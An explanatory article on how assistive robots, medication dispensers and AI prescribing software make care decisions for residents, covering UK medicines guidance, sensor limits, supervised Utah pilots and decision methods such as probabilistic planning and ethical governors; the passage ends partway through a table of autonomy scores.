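# Assistive robots making care decisions for residents: safety, assurance and the role of carers

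## What care decisions do robots make, and who decides about medicines now?

An assistive robot is a machine that senses and acts in a person's living space to help with daily life or care. Some move from room to room, and others sit on a table and talk. Medication robots are stationary dispensers that release pre-packed doses at set times, prompt the person to take them and report missed doses. Residents and their carers both interact directly with these machines. Here, "residents" means people who receive care, whether in a care home, in assisted living or in their own homes, and "carers" means anyone who gives that care, from paid agency staff to family members.

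A robot's "decision" is usually modest. A person enters a schedule, and at eight in the morning the software selects an action when nobody is there to do so. A needless reminder is a small nuisance, but leaving a Parkinson's tablet behind a locked door can do serious harm.

### From prescription to review

The rules differ between countries. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has detailed guidance for care homes, which gives a good outline of the process.

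A health professional, often the resident's GP (family doctor), prescribes the medicine. NICE wants the instructions to be specific, to include the medicine's purpose and the expected length of treatment where relevant, and to avoid the phrase "as directed". The prescriber must assume that the resident has mental capacity, the legal ability to make this decision at this time, and must assess it if there is cause for concern. The home then orders the medicine, a pharmacy or a dispensing doctor supplies it, and staff check the delivery against the order.

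NICE assumes that residents look after and take their own medicines unless a risk assessment indicates otherwise. If a resident can't, trained staff whom the home has assessed as competent give the medicines. They check for the right resident, medicine, route, dose and time, and respect the resident's right to refuse. They sign the record only when the resident has taken the medicine, complete it before moving on to the next resident, and note when and why they did not give a dose.

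After that, staff check day to day whether the treatment is working and watch for reactions. A named health professional is responsible for each resident's medication review, which also involves the resident or their family and may include a pharmacist, a nurse or care home staff. Reviews must be no more than a year apart.

In home care, the same work is shared among more people, most of whom are not in the home at any given moment. The CQC (Care Quality Commission), which regulates care services in England, counts three things as medicines support: prompting a person, helping to get medicines out of their packaging, and administering them. The care plan determines which of these a home care worker may do. According to NICE's *Help to manage your medicines if you receive social care at home*, the plan should name who helps with each medicine and how. Relatives may give some doses. A worker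 may leave a tablet out for later only after agreeing it with the person and assessing the risk. This rule is relevant to dispensers, which do much the same thing several times a day.

When a resident refuses a medicine, following the chart is not enough. She may feel sick from the last dose, have trouble swallowing, object to the medicine, or not understand what it is. NICE asks staff to record the circumstances and her reason, if she will give one, and to tell the prescriber, with her agreement, if she keeps refusing. If she has capacity, staff may not hide the tablet in her food. If she lacks it, they may do so only after a formal capacity assessment and a best interests meeting with the prescriber, a pharmacist and a relative or advocate. A simple sensor detects only that the tablet was not taken. It cannot distinguish between these reasons for refusing, or tell a refusal from a dose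 missed because the resident was asleep or out.

As-needed medicines, such as painkillers or something for anxiety, are harder still because they have no set time on the chart, so somebody has to judge when the resident needs one. Under CQC guidance, the care plan should describe the signs to look for, including non-verbal cues in people who cannot ask, along with the maximum daily dose, the minimum gap between doses and what to try before giving the medicine. Staff should first try to relieve distress or agitation without medicine. When they do give a medicine, they record why and whether it worked. NICE also tells staff to keep as-needed medicines in their original packaging, which makes them unsuitable for a machine that dispenses pre-packed doses.

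### Six levels of decision

A machine could take over different amounts of this work. The levels below start with the least authority over treatment.

| Level | Example | Who does it without a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A voice reminds the resident at 8 a.m. that the morning tablets are due | Care staff or a relative |
| Release or lock a dose | A dispenser opens at 8 a.m. and, after several unanswered reminders, locks the dose away | Staff who hold the medicines, or the resident |
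| Record | Software logs a dose as taken when the resident answers "yes" | The member of staff who gave the dose |
| Alert a carer | A message reports that the resident has not responded since breakfast | Whoever notices |
| Advise on treatment | Software recommends to a doctor that a blood-pressure prescription continue | A pharmacist, nurse or review team |
| Change treatment | Software starts a new medicine or halves a dose | The prescriber |

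How much authority a device has over treatment is a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes can do. The lock stops a resident from taking the morning tablets at noon and the noon tablets an hour later, but it also turns a late dose into a missed one. The CQC lists time-sensitive medicines, including insulin and Parkinson's medicines, for which a delayed or missed dose may seriously harm the patient. Whoever sets the lock's timing has therefore made a clinical judgement in advance, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

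Mistakes in recording can affect a resident's treatment, even though recording looks like the most harmless item in the table. The English rule is that a medicine is recorded as taken only after the resident has swallowed it. A dispenser can register that a compartment is empty, and a talking robot can register that someone said yes, but neither shows that the resident took the tablet. A doctor who later reads a seemingly complete record may well adjust the treatment based on it.

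### Robots in homes and in laboratories

A home medication robot that locks doses combines the first four levels. It sounds a reminder, releases the dose when the resident responds, and keeps a log. If the reminders go unanswered, it locks the dose away and messages a carer. Companies already sell automatic dispensers, but the research literature mostly concerns earlier stages of development. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* (Gargioni, Fogli and Baroni, 2024) covers 56 papers published between 2013 and early 2023. Thirty-five presented a design study or a very preliminary prototype, 13 a working prototype, and only eight dealt with commercial products. One design was a mobile phone case with three small cabinets, whose magnetic locks open only when the case is attached to the phone. These counts reflect what engineers publish, so they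 are little help in estimating how many homes have a dispenser.

GenieConnect, a talking robot used in home care, asks people about their medicines but does not handle the tablets, which remains a job for people. The British home-care company Cera is introducing it across the UK, and nearly 1,000 people receive home care through it, according to The Independent's *If it tells me to walk, I get my stick*. One of them, Tara, has learning disabilities and very limited vision. Every day the robot asks her aloud whether she has taken her medication and drunk enough water, and it reminds her of video calls with her carers. It stores her answers, and it alerts the care team if a user is unresponsive or disengaged.

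That puts GenieConnect at the prompt, record and alert levels. The software also analyses the stored answers to inform later decisions about care. The Independent gives no details of the analysis, so it is unclear whether the software produces a chart for the care team or something closer to advice.

Hello Robot makes Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, and sells the current model, Stretch 4, for nearly $30,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes one that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Several times a day, the robot starts an exercise video or prompts him to eat or drink, and his programmed routine includes medicine reminders. It uses its own cameras and sensors, and others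 around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. The prompts about washing, for instance, start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom.

Stretch prompts Brian to take his medicines, and it can help a person read the small print on a prescription bottle. Its gripper can hold out a water bottle, but the article doesn't describe the robot releasing, locking or recording any doses. The bigger change is in how much the family relies on the robot. Brenda now leaves her husband with it when she goes out for groceries. This is one happy household in a research pilot, so it shows that the arrangement can work but is weak evidence of how often it would.

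Most mobile care robots have not reached practical use. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023) identified 39 systems in publications up to January 2022. Some systems appeared at more than one stage, so the review lists 45 entries: 13 in development, 11 in laboratory tests, 14 in field tests and seven in practical use. One robot, Ed, talks people with dementia through making tea and washing their hands. Another, Care-O-bot 4, serves snacks and drinks in care homes. None of the review's six fields of use is prescribing or choosing treatment. However, the review excluded stationary machines, including dispensers, and its last literature search is nearly five years old.

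In late 2026, the first four levels are in daily use. Dispensers do the releasing and locking, and talking robots like GenieConnect do much of the rest. Robots that weigh a resident's wishes against the risk of a missed dose before deciding what to do are still research systems. None of the robots described above changes a treatment or recommends one to a doctor.

### Software that renews prescriptions

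Software without a robot has gone further. Doctronic, an online service with no sensors in people's homes, takes part in renewing prescriptions in Utah under the state's "regulatory sandbox", which waives particular rules so that companies can test products. Since January 2026 people in Utah have been able to choose from about 190 medicines, answer a few questions and pay $4 for a renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the software to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The software may not start a medicine, alter a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

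Doctors are supposed to step back in stages from Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot in Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes three phases. At first, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Next, clinicians review each renewal soon after it has gone out. Finally, the software renews largely on its own and clinicians check a random sample. Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state declined, saying physicians were still reviewing every renewal. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, a doctor still had to approve each renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia,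 de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic is therefore at the fifth level for now, where the software advises and a doctor decides.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They also thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. The 91% agreement is less reassuring because the physicians relied on information the software had gathered, so they too would have lacked anything it failed to ask about. Nonalgorithmic also relays figures that the radio station KUER published in October, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. That is about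 a quarter, far below 72%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Among the renewals under review, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

A second Utah pilot reaches the top level, for a very mild class of medicine. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering an app that scores a patient's acne from facial photographs and selects a treatment, including a first-time prescription. The app chooses from eight creams, gels and other topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, they check prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and from then on they check at least a tenth of prescriptions each month. To advance, the app's decisions must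 match the reviewers' at least 95% of the time, and it must stop and hand over every case that should go to a physician, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

Many care home residents cannot answer an app's questions for themselves, unlike most adults with acne or most people on stable long-term medicines. In care homes, NICE reserves prescribing by telephone, video or online for exceptional circumstances, and it warns prescribers that not all staff there are trained to help with the assessment.

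## What does the robot sense, and what must people tell it?

When a medication robot opens a compartment at eight in the morning, it acts on information people gave it days or weeks earlier about which medicines the resident takes, at what times, and which tablets are in the compartment. Its sensors matter mostly afterwards, when the software must work out whether the resident took the dose. The table lists the main inputs. A simple dispenser has only the first four inputs and a sensor that detects when a dose is removed.

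| Input | What it provides | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription list | Medicines and doses | Changes that nobody has entered yet |
| Schedule | Times to prompt, release and lock | Whether the resident is asleep, out or feeling sick |
| Loaded doses | The tablets available for each time | Whether they match the current prescription |
| Carer's judgement | Who can use the robot | Whether that person can still use it in six months |
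| Resident's answers, by voice or touchscreen | "Yes, I've taken it" | Whether the answer is right |
| Dose-removal sensor | An opened or empty compartment | Where the tablet went |
| Camera | A bottle, a tablet, a hand | Whether the resident swallowed |
| Motion sensor on the wrist or throat | A movement that looks like taking a tablet | Which tablet, or whether there was one |
| Heart or glucose wearable | A reading from the body | Why the reading changed |
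| Pain or fall detection | A possible problem | What caused it, or what treatment would help |

### The list, the loaded doses and the choice of user

*Effect of robot for medication management* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023) describes how people set up a robot in Finnish home care. A pharmacy packs two weeks of regular medicines into single-dose bags, and a home care worker loads the bags into the robot, which then follows its schedule. Once it has locked away a missed dose, only home care staff can open the robot. If a doctor halves a dose the day after the pharmacy seals the bags, the robot will keep releasing the old dose on schedule until someone replaces the bags.

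This kind of error can last a long time. Bø, Halvorsen and colleagues (2023), in *Illuminating determinants of implementation of non-dispensing pharmacist services in home care*, interviewed nine health workers in Norwegian home care, where most patients also get machine-packed doses. In one account, somebody left a tablet out of a patient's packs by mistake, and it stayed out for two months. No robot was involved, and one probably wouldn't have helped. It would have dispensed every pack on time, the patient would have swallowed everything in it, and the log would have shown two months of perfect adherence (the share of prescribed doses taken as prescribed).

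The rest of the interviews make the two months easier to believe. Staff had to compare the hospital's medication list with their own, the GP's and the pharmacy's. When the lists disagreed, they sent the GP an electronic message. The GP had five days to reply, and a correction could take a week. The packing service had its own deadline for changes to the next batch. Nurses trusted the packs so little that they spent several hours every other week checking them against the latest lists. They often opened packs to add or remove a tablet. Bø and colleagues didn't count the discrepancies, so the interviews give no error rate.

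Registered nurses in Sweden made a similar complaint in *A Smart Home System for Information Sharing, Health Assessments, and Medication Self-Management* (Norell Pejner, Ourique de Morais and colleagues, 2019), attributing most medication deviations to incorrect lists and unclear prescriptions. This is the opinion of only four nurses rather than a measurement. If they are right, most errors happen before the dispenser's sensors have anything to register. The nurses also pointed out that some tablets don't fit into dispensers, so a dispenser can't register missed doses of those medicines.

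Carers also decide who gets a robot. In the Finnish trial they proposed it only for people who took regular tablets, wanted the robot and could use it on their own. They did not propose it for people with problems such as poor eyesight or memory disorders, and a team leader made the final decision. This precaution was sensible, but it makes the trial weak evidence about residents with dementia. A Welsh pilot offered two kinds of dispenser more widely, to adults who had trouble with medicines because of sensory loss, cognitive impairment or poor dexterity. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital dispensing device pilot helps participants remain in their own homes* quotes the Welsh government as saying that four out of five could use the device successfully. Somebody has to identify the people who can't use it, and keep checking those who can, because their ability to manage may change within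 months.

### A removed dose is not a swallowed dose

The eDosette, a Canadian prototype, shows how much a device can infer when it records a dose as "taken". It is a box in which people keep their ordinary pill organiser or blister pack between doses. A camera inside photographs the pack every hour and sends the pictures over the internet. *Developing and testing an electronic medication administration monitoring device* (Siu, Mangin and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-week trial in the homes of ten people aged 65 or over, none diagnosed with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. If a compartment was full at nine and empty at ten, the record gave ten o'clock as the time of the dose. A partly empty compartment also counted as a dose taken, so someone could leave a tablet behind and still appear to have taken the dose.

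Pictures were missing or too poor to use for 22 of 418 doses (5%). That is a good result for a prototype, but people had to read the pictures. The software had worked on laboratory images with controlled lighting but failed on images from real homes, where outside light got in, packs moved around and tablets overlapped. A research assistant compiled the records by hand and a second person checked them. They found that only two doses were missed and 79 were taken outside a two-hour window around the person's usual time.

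Dispensing logs can overstate or understate the doses people take. Unick, Mattocks and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness*, followed 99 American adults who used Medherent, a wall-mounted dispenser. The user presses a button and enters a personal code, and the device logs the dose as dispensed. Unick and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm that anyone swallowed it. People could also get tablets elsewhere, for example when staff opened a faulty device, and the log would lack those doses even if they were taken. The paper treats the dispensing rate as a lower bound on adherence, which is correct only if people swallow nearly everything they take out.

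Many people who open an electronic pillbox probably do take the dose. Rifampicin, a standard tuberculosis drug, discolours urine, so a urine test is a fairly direct check on whether a patient has taken it. *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, a systematic review, includes a study that compared electronic pillboxes with unannounced urine tests at patients' homes. The pillboxes registered a dose in every case where the urine test was positive, and in about 5% of cases where it was negative. Comparisons with pill counts were much less consistent. In three studies, the boxes correctly identified between 25% and 99% of patients whose pill counts showed perfect adherence. Tuberculosis patients are also a poor stand-in for residents with dementia, who may take a tablet out, put it down and forget about it.

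A camera can at least check which medicine someone is holding. *Medication adherence management for in-home geriatric care with a companion robot* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a table-top robot, used with a second camera worn on the chest, that recognises 13 medicines. In tests on photographs, it identified ten of the 13 without error, and most of its mistakes involved medicines of similar shape or colour. In a later trial, 35 volunteers each picked up the wrong medicine or the wrong dose, and the robot corrected them. When they picked up the right one and mimed taking it, the robot recorded the medicine as taken.

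Miming is a reasonable way to test a prototype, but it also shows that the system does not detect whether a tablet is swallowed, since a resident who holds up the right tablet and then spits it out would leave the same record. One older volunteer's hand shook, which made recognition worse. Liang and colleagues state that people with dementia cannot use the current system.

Other devices try to detect when someone takes a tablet. *Medication Management Initiatives Using Wearable Devices*, a scoping review, describes a throat sensor that detected swallowing with about 90% accuracy. It also describes a smartwatch that was even more accurate using arm movements, although lifting a tablet looks much like lifting a glass of water. In *Monitoring Opioid-Use-Disorder Treatment Adherence Using Smartwatch Gesture Recognition*, a smartwatch system was good at distinguishing taking medicine from everyday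 movements, but the participants were only simulating taking it. Gargioni and colleagues describe a dispenser that monitors whether the patient takes the medicine, a feature meant especially for people with dementia. Its developers tested it in a laboratory on 20 university staff and students.

The best evidence of swallowing comes from a sensor inside the medicine. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a version of the antipsychotic aripiprazole with a sensor that signals to a skin patch when it meets stomach fluid. According to *The LAI–Oral Antipsychotic Efficacy–Effectiveness Paradox in Schizophrenia*, the manufacturer has since discontinued it. *Feasibility, acceptability, and user perspective of a next-generation wrist-worn receiver* describes a newer system, which 15 people taking HIV-prevention pills tried for 30 days. One person's wrist receiver was faulty and could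 not detect any pills. In January 2026, MIT News' *Pills that communicate from the stomach could improve medication adherence* described a capsule that confirms within ten minutes that it has been swallowed and then mostly dissolves, but so far researchers have tested it only in animals. To get this kind of proof, a care home would need a sensor in every dose and a receiver near every resident.

### What imperfect detection does to a day's records

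The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A group of care homes gives 160 doses a day through robots, and residents take 144 of them (90%) and miss 16. The detector confirms 98% of the doses that residents take, but it also wrongly confirms 20% of those they miss, perhaps because a tablet left the compartment and ended up in a pocket. A carer receives an alert for every unconfirmed dose.

| | Recorded as taken | Alert sent |
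|---|---|---|
| 144 doses taken | 141.1 | 2.9 |
| 16 doses missed | 3.2 | 12.8 |

Carers get about 16 alerts a day, of which about 2.9 are false. False alerts take up time, but a carer who checks one may discover the mistake. The robot also records 3.2 missed doses a day as taken, or about 22 a week. These errors are worse because nobody has a reason to check them, and anyone arguing that the system is safe would have to account for them.

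The daily total does not reveal the errors because the two kinds nearly cancel out. The robot records 144.3 doses as taken, or 90.2%, which is almost exactly the true figure. The errors may not cancel out for an individual resident. Someone who takes only half of her doses would appear to take 59% (98% of the half she takes, plus 20% of the half she misses). If she regularly removes tablets and hides them, a removal sensor would wrongly record nearly all of her missed doses as taken, and her record could look perfect.

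### Asking the resident

GenieConnect asks people about their medicines, which is easy to do, but their answers aren't always right. Eight of the ten eDosette users scored in the top band of an adherence questionnaire, while the device put their adherence at between 64% and 100%. They hardly missed a dose, so most of that gap was about timing. But a resident with a failing memory can sincerely report taking a dose that they missed. Staff records have gaps too. One of the Norwegian health workers said that they often forgot to document doses at the busiest times of day.

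Speech-recognition software can also transcribe a resident's answer wrongly. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, ran recordings of 83 older Americans through two versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. It averaged 0.32 for people with dementia, about 0.14 for people with mild cognitive impairment and about 0.12 for people with normal cognition.

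Those figures are hard to apply directly to a medication robot. The gap was largest for commands to household devices such as lights, and the groups were roughly equal on commands about reminders. The larger of the two Whisper versions also made fewer errors, especially for people with dementia, and still larger versions exist. However, everyone read short scripted commands aloud, and Cohn and colleagues expect spontaneous speech to be harder to recognise. They also excluded four people with severe impairment. A plain yes or no may be easier to recognise than a sentence, but an error in that one word would still make the record wrong.

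A touchscreen avoids mishearing but requires decent eyesight and a steady finger. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends large on-screen prompts as a fallback when speech fails. It also advises operators to log how often the robot starts listening by mistake and how many alerts it sends, to help them improve the robot.

Developers also have to decide whether the robot should ask before it records something. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three ways of logging a dose with 53 people. One required confirmation, one logged automatically and offered an undo button, and one logged automatically with no routine way to undo it. The fully automatic version interrupted people least, but they trusted it less and rated it lower for autonomy and dignity. An undo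 button lets people correct the record, but only if they notice the mistake.

### A robot that finds the bottle

*Assist-As-Needed* combines several of these inputs in one machine. Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *Assist-As-Needed*, wanted to help people with dementia who forget where their medicines are. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, and added a depth camera to its head and a small computer to its back. The process works like this:

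1. Beforehand, the researchers drive the robot around to build a map and mark the places where a pill bottle might be.
2. The robot works out its own position on the map, plans a route and leads the person to one of the marked places.
3. It stops and turns its head from 30 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other, taking pictures. An object detector, trained with 1,200 images, looks for a pill bottle and a water bottle. If it finds no pill bottle, the robot moves on to the next place.
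4. The depth camera measures the distance to the bottle, and the software calculates its position. A bottle that appears *u* pixels to the side of the picture's centre, at distance *Z*, is *uZ/f* to the side of the camera, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The robot turns its head towards that position and points at it.
5. The person presses a button on the tablet on Pepper's chest and speaks. Whisper turns the speech into text.
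6. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, interprets the text and produces the next instruction, such as opening the bottle, taking the prescribed number of pills or drinking some water. After each step the robot asks for confirmation, or repeats itself if there is no answer. At the end it asks whether the person has taken the medicine.

Much of this depends on information people supplied. They marked the places to search, and the prescription must also be supplied. The process has no step for reading the label or counting tablets, so the final "taken" is based on what the person says.

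Twelve healthy adults, nine of them aged 20 to 30, tested the system in a university laboratory. In one condition they searched for the bottle themselves, and the robot gave brief spoken hints if they asked. In the other, the robot led them to the bottle and pointed at it. Eye-tracking glasses measured the time from entering the room to first looking at the right bottle. It averaged 91.8 seconds when participants searched themselves and 29.7 seconds when the robot led them.

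That is three times as fast, but some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants searched on their own and "then repeated the activity with robot guidance". Gangaraju and colleagues report no group that used the robot first, so the order appears to have been fixed. There was a 15-minute break, and the researchers moved the bottle and rearranged the objects around it, so participants couldn't rely on remembering where it was. By the second round, however, they knew the room, the bottle and the robot. The robot also had a marked map and the participants didn't, so some of the 62 seconds saved came from information the researchers had entered in advance.

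The task ended when the participant opened an empty bottle, so the test measured how quickly healthy people find a bottle and not whether anyone takes their medicine. Participants complained of slow responses, and the recording buttons confused some of them. Residents with dementia would probably have more difficulty.

### Falls, heart readings and pain

A care robot needs to know about falls because a resident who ignores a reminder may be lying on the floor, and because a fall can be a reason to review a sedative or a blood-pressure tablet. Fall detectors do very well in laboratories, but real falls are harder to detect. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a scoping review, lists a device with 100% accuracy, based on seven people performing 35 pretend falls and 70 other movements. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable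 AI for real-time fall detection*, a camera system monitored people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders over 267 days of observation. It detected 39 of 74 falls, while the facility's staff reported only 21. Only 45% of its alerts were real falls. After an update, it detected 23 of 34 falls, but its alerts were no more reliable.

That camera missed almost half of the falls but was still better than the existing system. A robot could reasonably call somebody in response to such an alert, but the alert would be a poor basis for withholding a dose.

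Heart wearables have similar limits. *Monitoring Atrial Fibrillation Using Wearable Digital Technologies* cites research in which consumer smartwatches detected up to 82% of episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients who had already undergone a procedure for it. A glucose sensor could warn of low blood sugar before an insulin dose. Neither reading shows whether the resident has taken their morning tablet. None of the medication robots and dispensers tested in the studies above used heart or glucose readings, although Liang and colleagues' wearable has room for a heart-rate sensor.

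Pain matters most in decisions about as-needed medicines, particularly when residents can't describe it. Care staff already widely use PainChek, a pain assessment app for phones and tablets. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* analysed more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) compared the app with an established pain scale in 103 American nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Agreement was 93% for no pain, 69% for mild, 75% for moderate and 83% for severe pain. The app's predictive value for severe pain was only 38%, which the researchers attributed to the small number of severe cases. Two of the five authors work for the app's maker.

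PainChek automates only a small part of its pain assessment. According to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, the software scans the face for three seconds and checks for nine features, each worth one point. A person then scores 33 more items, covering areas such as the resident's voice, movement and behaviour. A total of 7 to 11 counts as mild pain, and moderate pain starts at 12. A robot that could only scan faces could therefore score no more than nine points, so it would rate even severe pain as mild at most.

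## How does a robot choose between reminding, recording and calling a carer?

A robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She puts it off once, acknowledges the second reminder, and then doesn't take it. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose and wait for the next one, or call a carer.

Researchers call this choice the medication dilemma, and several groups have used versions of it to test how software might choose. Another reminder leaves the decision with the resident, but if she keeps putting off the dose, she will miss it. Recording the missed dose respects her decision, if she made one, but a carer who reads the log a few times a week may not find out for days. Calling a carer gets help to her soonest, but she may feel that the robot has reported her for skipping a tablet in her own home.

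### Timers and fixed rules

Locking dispensers use a timer and give a set number of reminders before calling a carer. Anyone can read this rule and predict what the machine will do. If the software allows separate settings for each medicine, a nurse can have it call after one reminder for insulin and after three for a vitamin tablet, which resolves much of the dilemma.

Exceptions are harder to handle because each needs its own rule and some way for the robot to detect it. For example, a resident who is asleep needs a different response from one who has told the nurse that she is stopping the medicine. One way to organise these exceptions is with SLEEC rules, which take the form "when this, then that, unless".

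A robot can also pass hard cases to a person. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) describes a design in which the robot asks the carer whenever a resident requests something outside the prescribed care. In the medication dilemma, though, calling the carer is already one of the three options, so a robot following this rule would always call. A care home with staff on site might accept that, but a home care agency with hundreds of clients probably wouldn't.

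The robot that Gangaraju and colleagues built is instead meant to increase its help in steps, starting with a spoken reminder, then adding gestures, and only then leading the person to the bottle. This suits someone who has forgotten the tablet or can't find it, but does little for someone who doesn't want to take it. The laboratory test compared two fixed levels of help, so it doesn't show whether the software can pick the right level.

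### Planning when the robot is unsure

A timer counts every unconfirmed dose as missed, whereas planning under uncertainty works with probabilities. The usual mathematical model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The software cannot observe the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates those probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected result over time. In the early 2000s, the Nursebot project used this kind of planning to control Pearl, a mobile robot with a touchscreen that helped older adults find their way and gave them timed medication reminders.

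The hypothetical detector from the previous section shows how the updating works. Residents missed 10% of their doses, and the detector failed to confirm 80% of those and 2% of the doses they took. For an unconfirmed dose, the probability that the resident missed it is

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.82.

The robot then asks her whether she took the dose. Suppose 95% of people who took it say yes, and so do 30% of people who didn't. If she says yes, the probability that she missed the dose falls to 58%.

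The robot should weigh the expected harm of a missed dose against the burden of calling a carer. Suppose a call has a burden of 1 unit, an unattended missed painkiller does 1 unit of harm, a missed insulin dose does 50, and a call prevents all of the harm. If there is a 58% chance that the dose was missed, calling about the painkiller prevents an expected 0.58 units of harm, which doesn't justify the call. Calling about the insulin prevents an expected 29 units, so the robot should call. It should call about insulin whenever the chance of a missed dose is above 2%, even though most of those calls would be false alarms.

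This way of planning also gives value to the information in an answer, so a second reminder can be worth giving for that alone. Its weakness is that somebody has to supply all the numbers. The probabilities can be measured in a trial, but the 50 is a value judgement, and different people would choose different figures.

### Principles learned from ethicists' cases

Ethicists may find it easier to say what a robot should do in a particular case than to give a number. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a series of systems on this idea. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), MedEthEx advised on medical dilemmas, and EthEl applied the same approach to reminding a patient to take her medication. GenEth, their more general system, can learn a principle for any kind of dilemma.

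*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes each action by how far it satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy. Each duty gets a whole number, which is negative if the action violates it. A case consists of two actions and ethicists' verdict on which is better. GenEth subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better action's and searches for a principle that fits every verdict.

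Their worked example is about driving, but a made-up medication example with two duties works the same way:

| Missed medicine | Call a carer (harm prevented, autonomy) | Don't call (harm prevented, autonomy) | Ethicists prefer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Don't call | (−2, 2) |
| Insulin | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | Call | (4, −2) |

GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it counts every action as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences the principle requires until the principle no longer accepts the reverse of any correct verdict. If the principle stops covering a correct verdict, GenEth adds an alternative clause. Here it could arrive at the principle that an action is preferable if it is at least 3 points better at preventing harm, or if it is no more than 3 points worse at preventing harm and no more than 1 point worse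 on autonomy. This principle gives the ethicists' answer in both cases.

For a blood-pressure tablet, calling might be 3 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. The principle then favours calling over not calling, and also not calling over calling, so the robot has no basis for choosing until the ethicists judge a similar case. That seems reasonable for software given two examples, but it means the quality of the principle depends on which cases people thought to include.

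To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminding, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60% of the questions came from cases on which GenEth had been trained, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 (85%). The most contested subject was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

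Anderson and Anderson argue that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, a robot could remind people to take their medicines, but it probably shouldn't try to persuade them if they refuse.

Anderson and Anderson also applied the approach to an eldercare robot. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* lists seven duties for it, including keeping commitments, staying ready (for example, keeping its battery charged), preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The robot compares its possible actions in pairs, ranks them by the learned principle and performs the highest-ranked one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents both a simulated and a physical version. An advantage of this design, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), is that the software can justify a choice by showing how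 the two options compared on each duty and which part of the principle decided between them.

### A governor with an adjustable character

One learned principle gives every home the same robot. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, wanted a robot that each home could adjust. They built an ethical governor, a software layer that checks a robot's possible actions against rules or values before the robot carries one out. They tested it on a simulated resident who puts off each reminder, then acknowledges it, and never takes the medicine. For each possible action, the governor does four things:

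1. It checks two rules. The robot must not disobey the resident's instructions, and if she acknowledged a reminder but did not take the medicine, the robot must report this to a carer.
2. It scores the action for the resident's autonomy and for her wellbeing.
3. It finds the three most similar cases in a store of opinions from one elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience, and gives closer cases more weight. The result is a verdict for or against the action and the value behind that verdict, for instance autonomy.
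4. If the rules and the practitioner's verdict disagree, it applies the robot's "character", which consists of three settings: concern for autonomy, concern for wellbeing, and willingness to take risks.

#### The scores

The autonomy scores are fixed:

| Action | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obey an instruction | 1 |
| Only record the missed dose | 0.5 |
| Act when the resident has given no instruction | 0 |
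| Follow up for the *f*-th time | −0.1*f* |
| Disobey the resident, or report to a carer | −0.7 |
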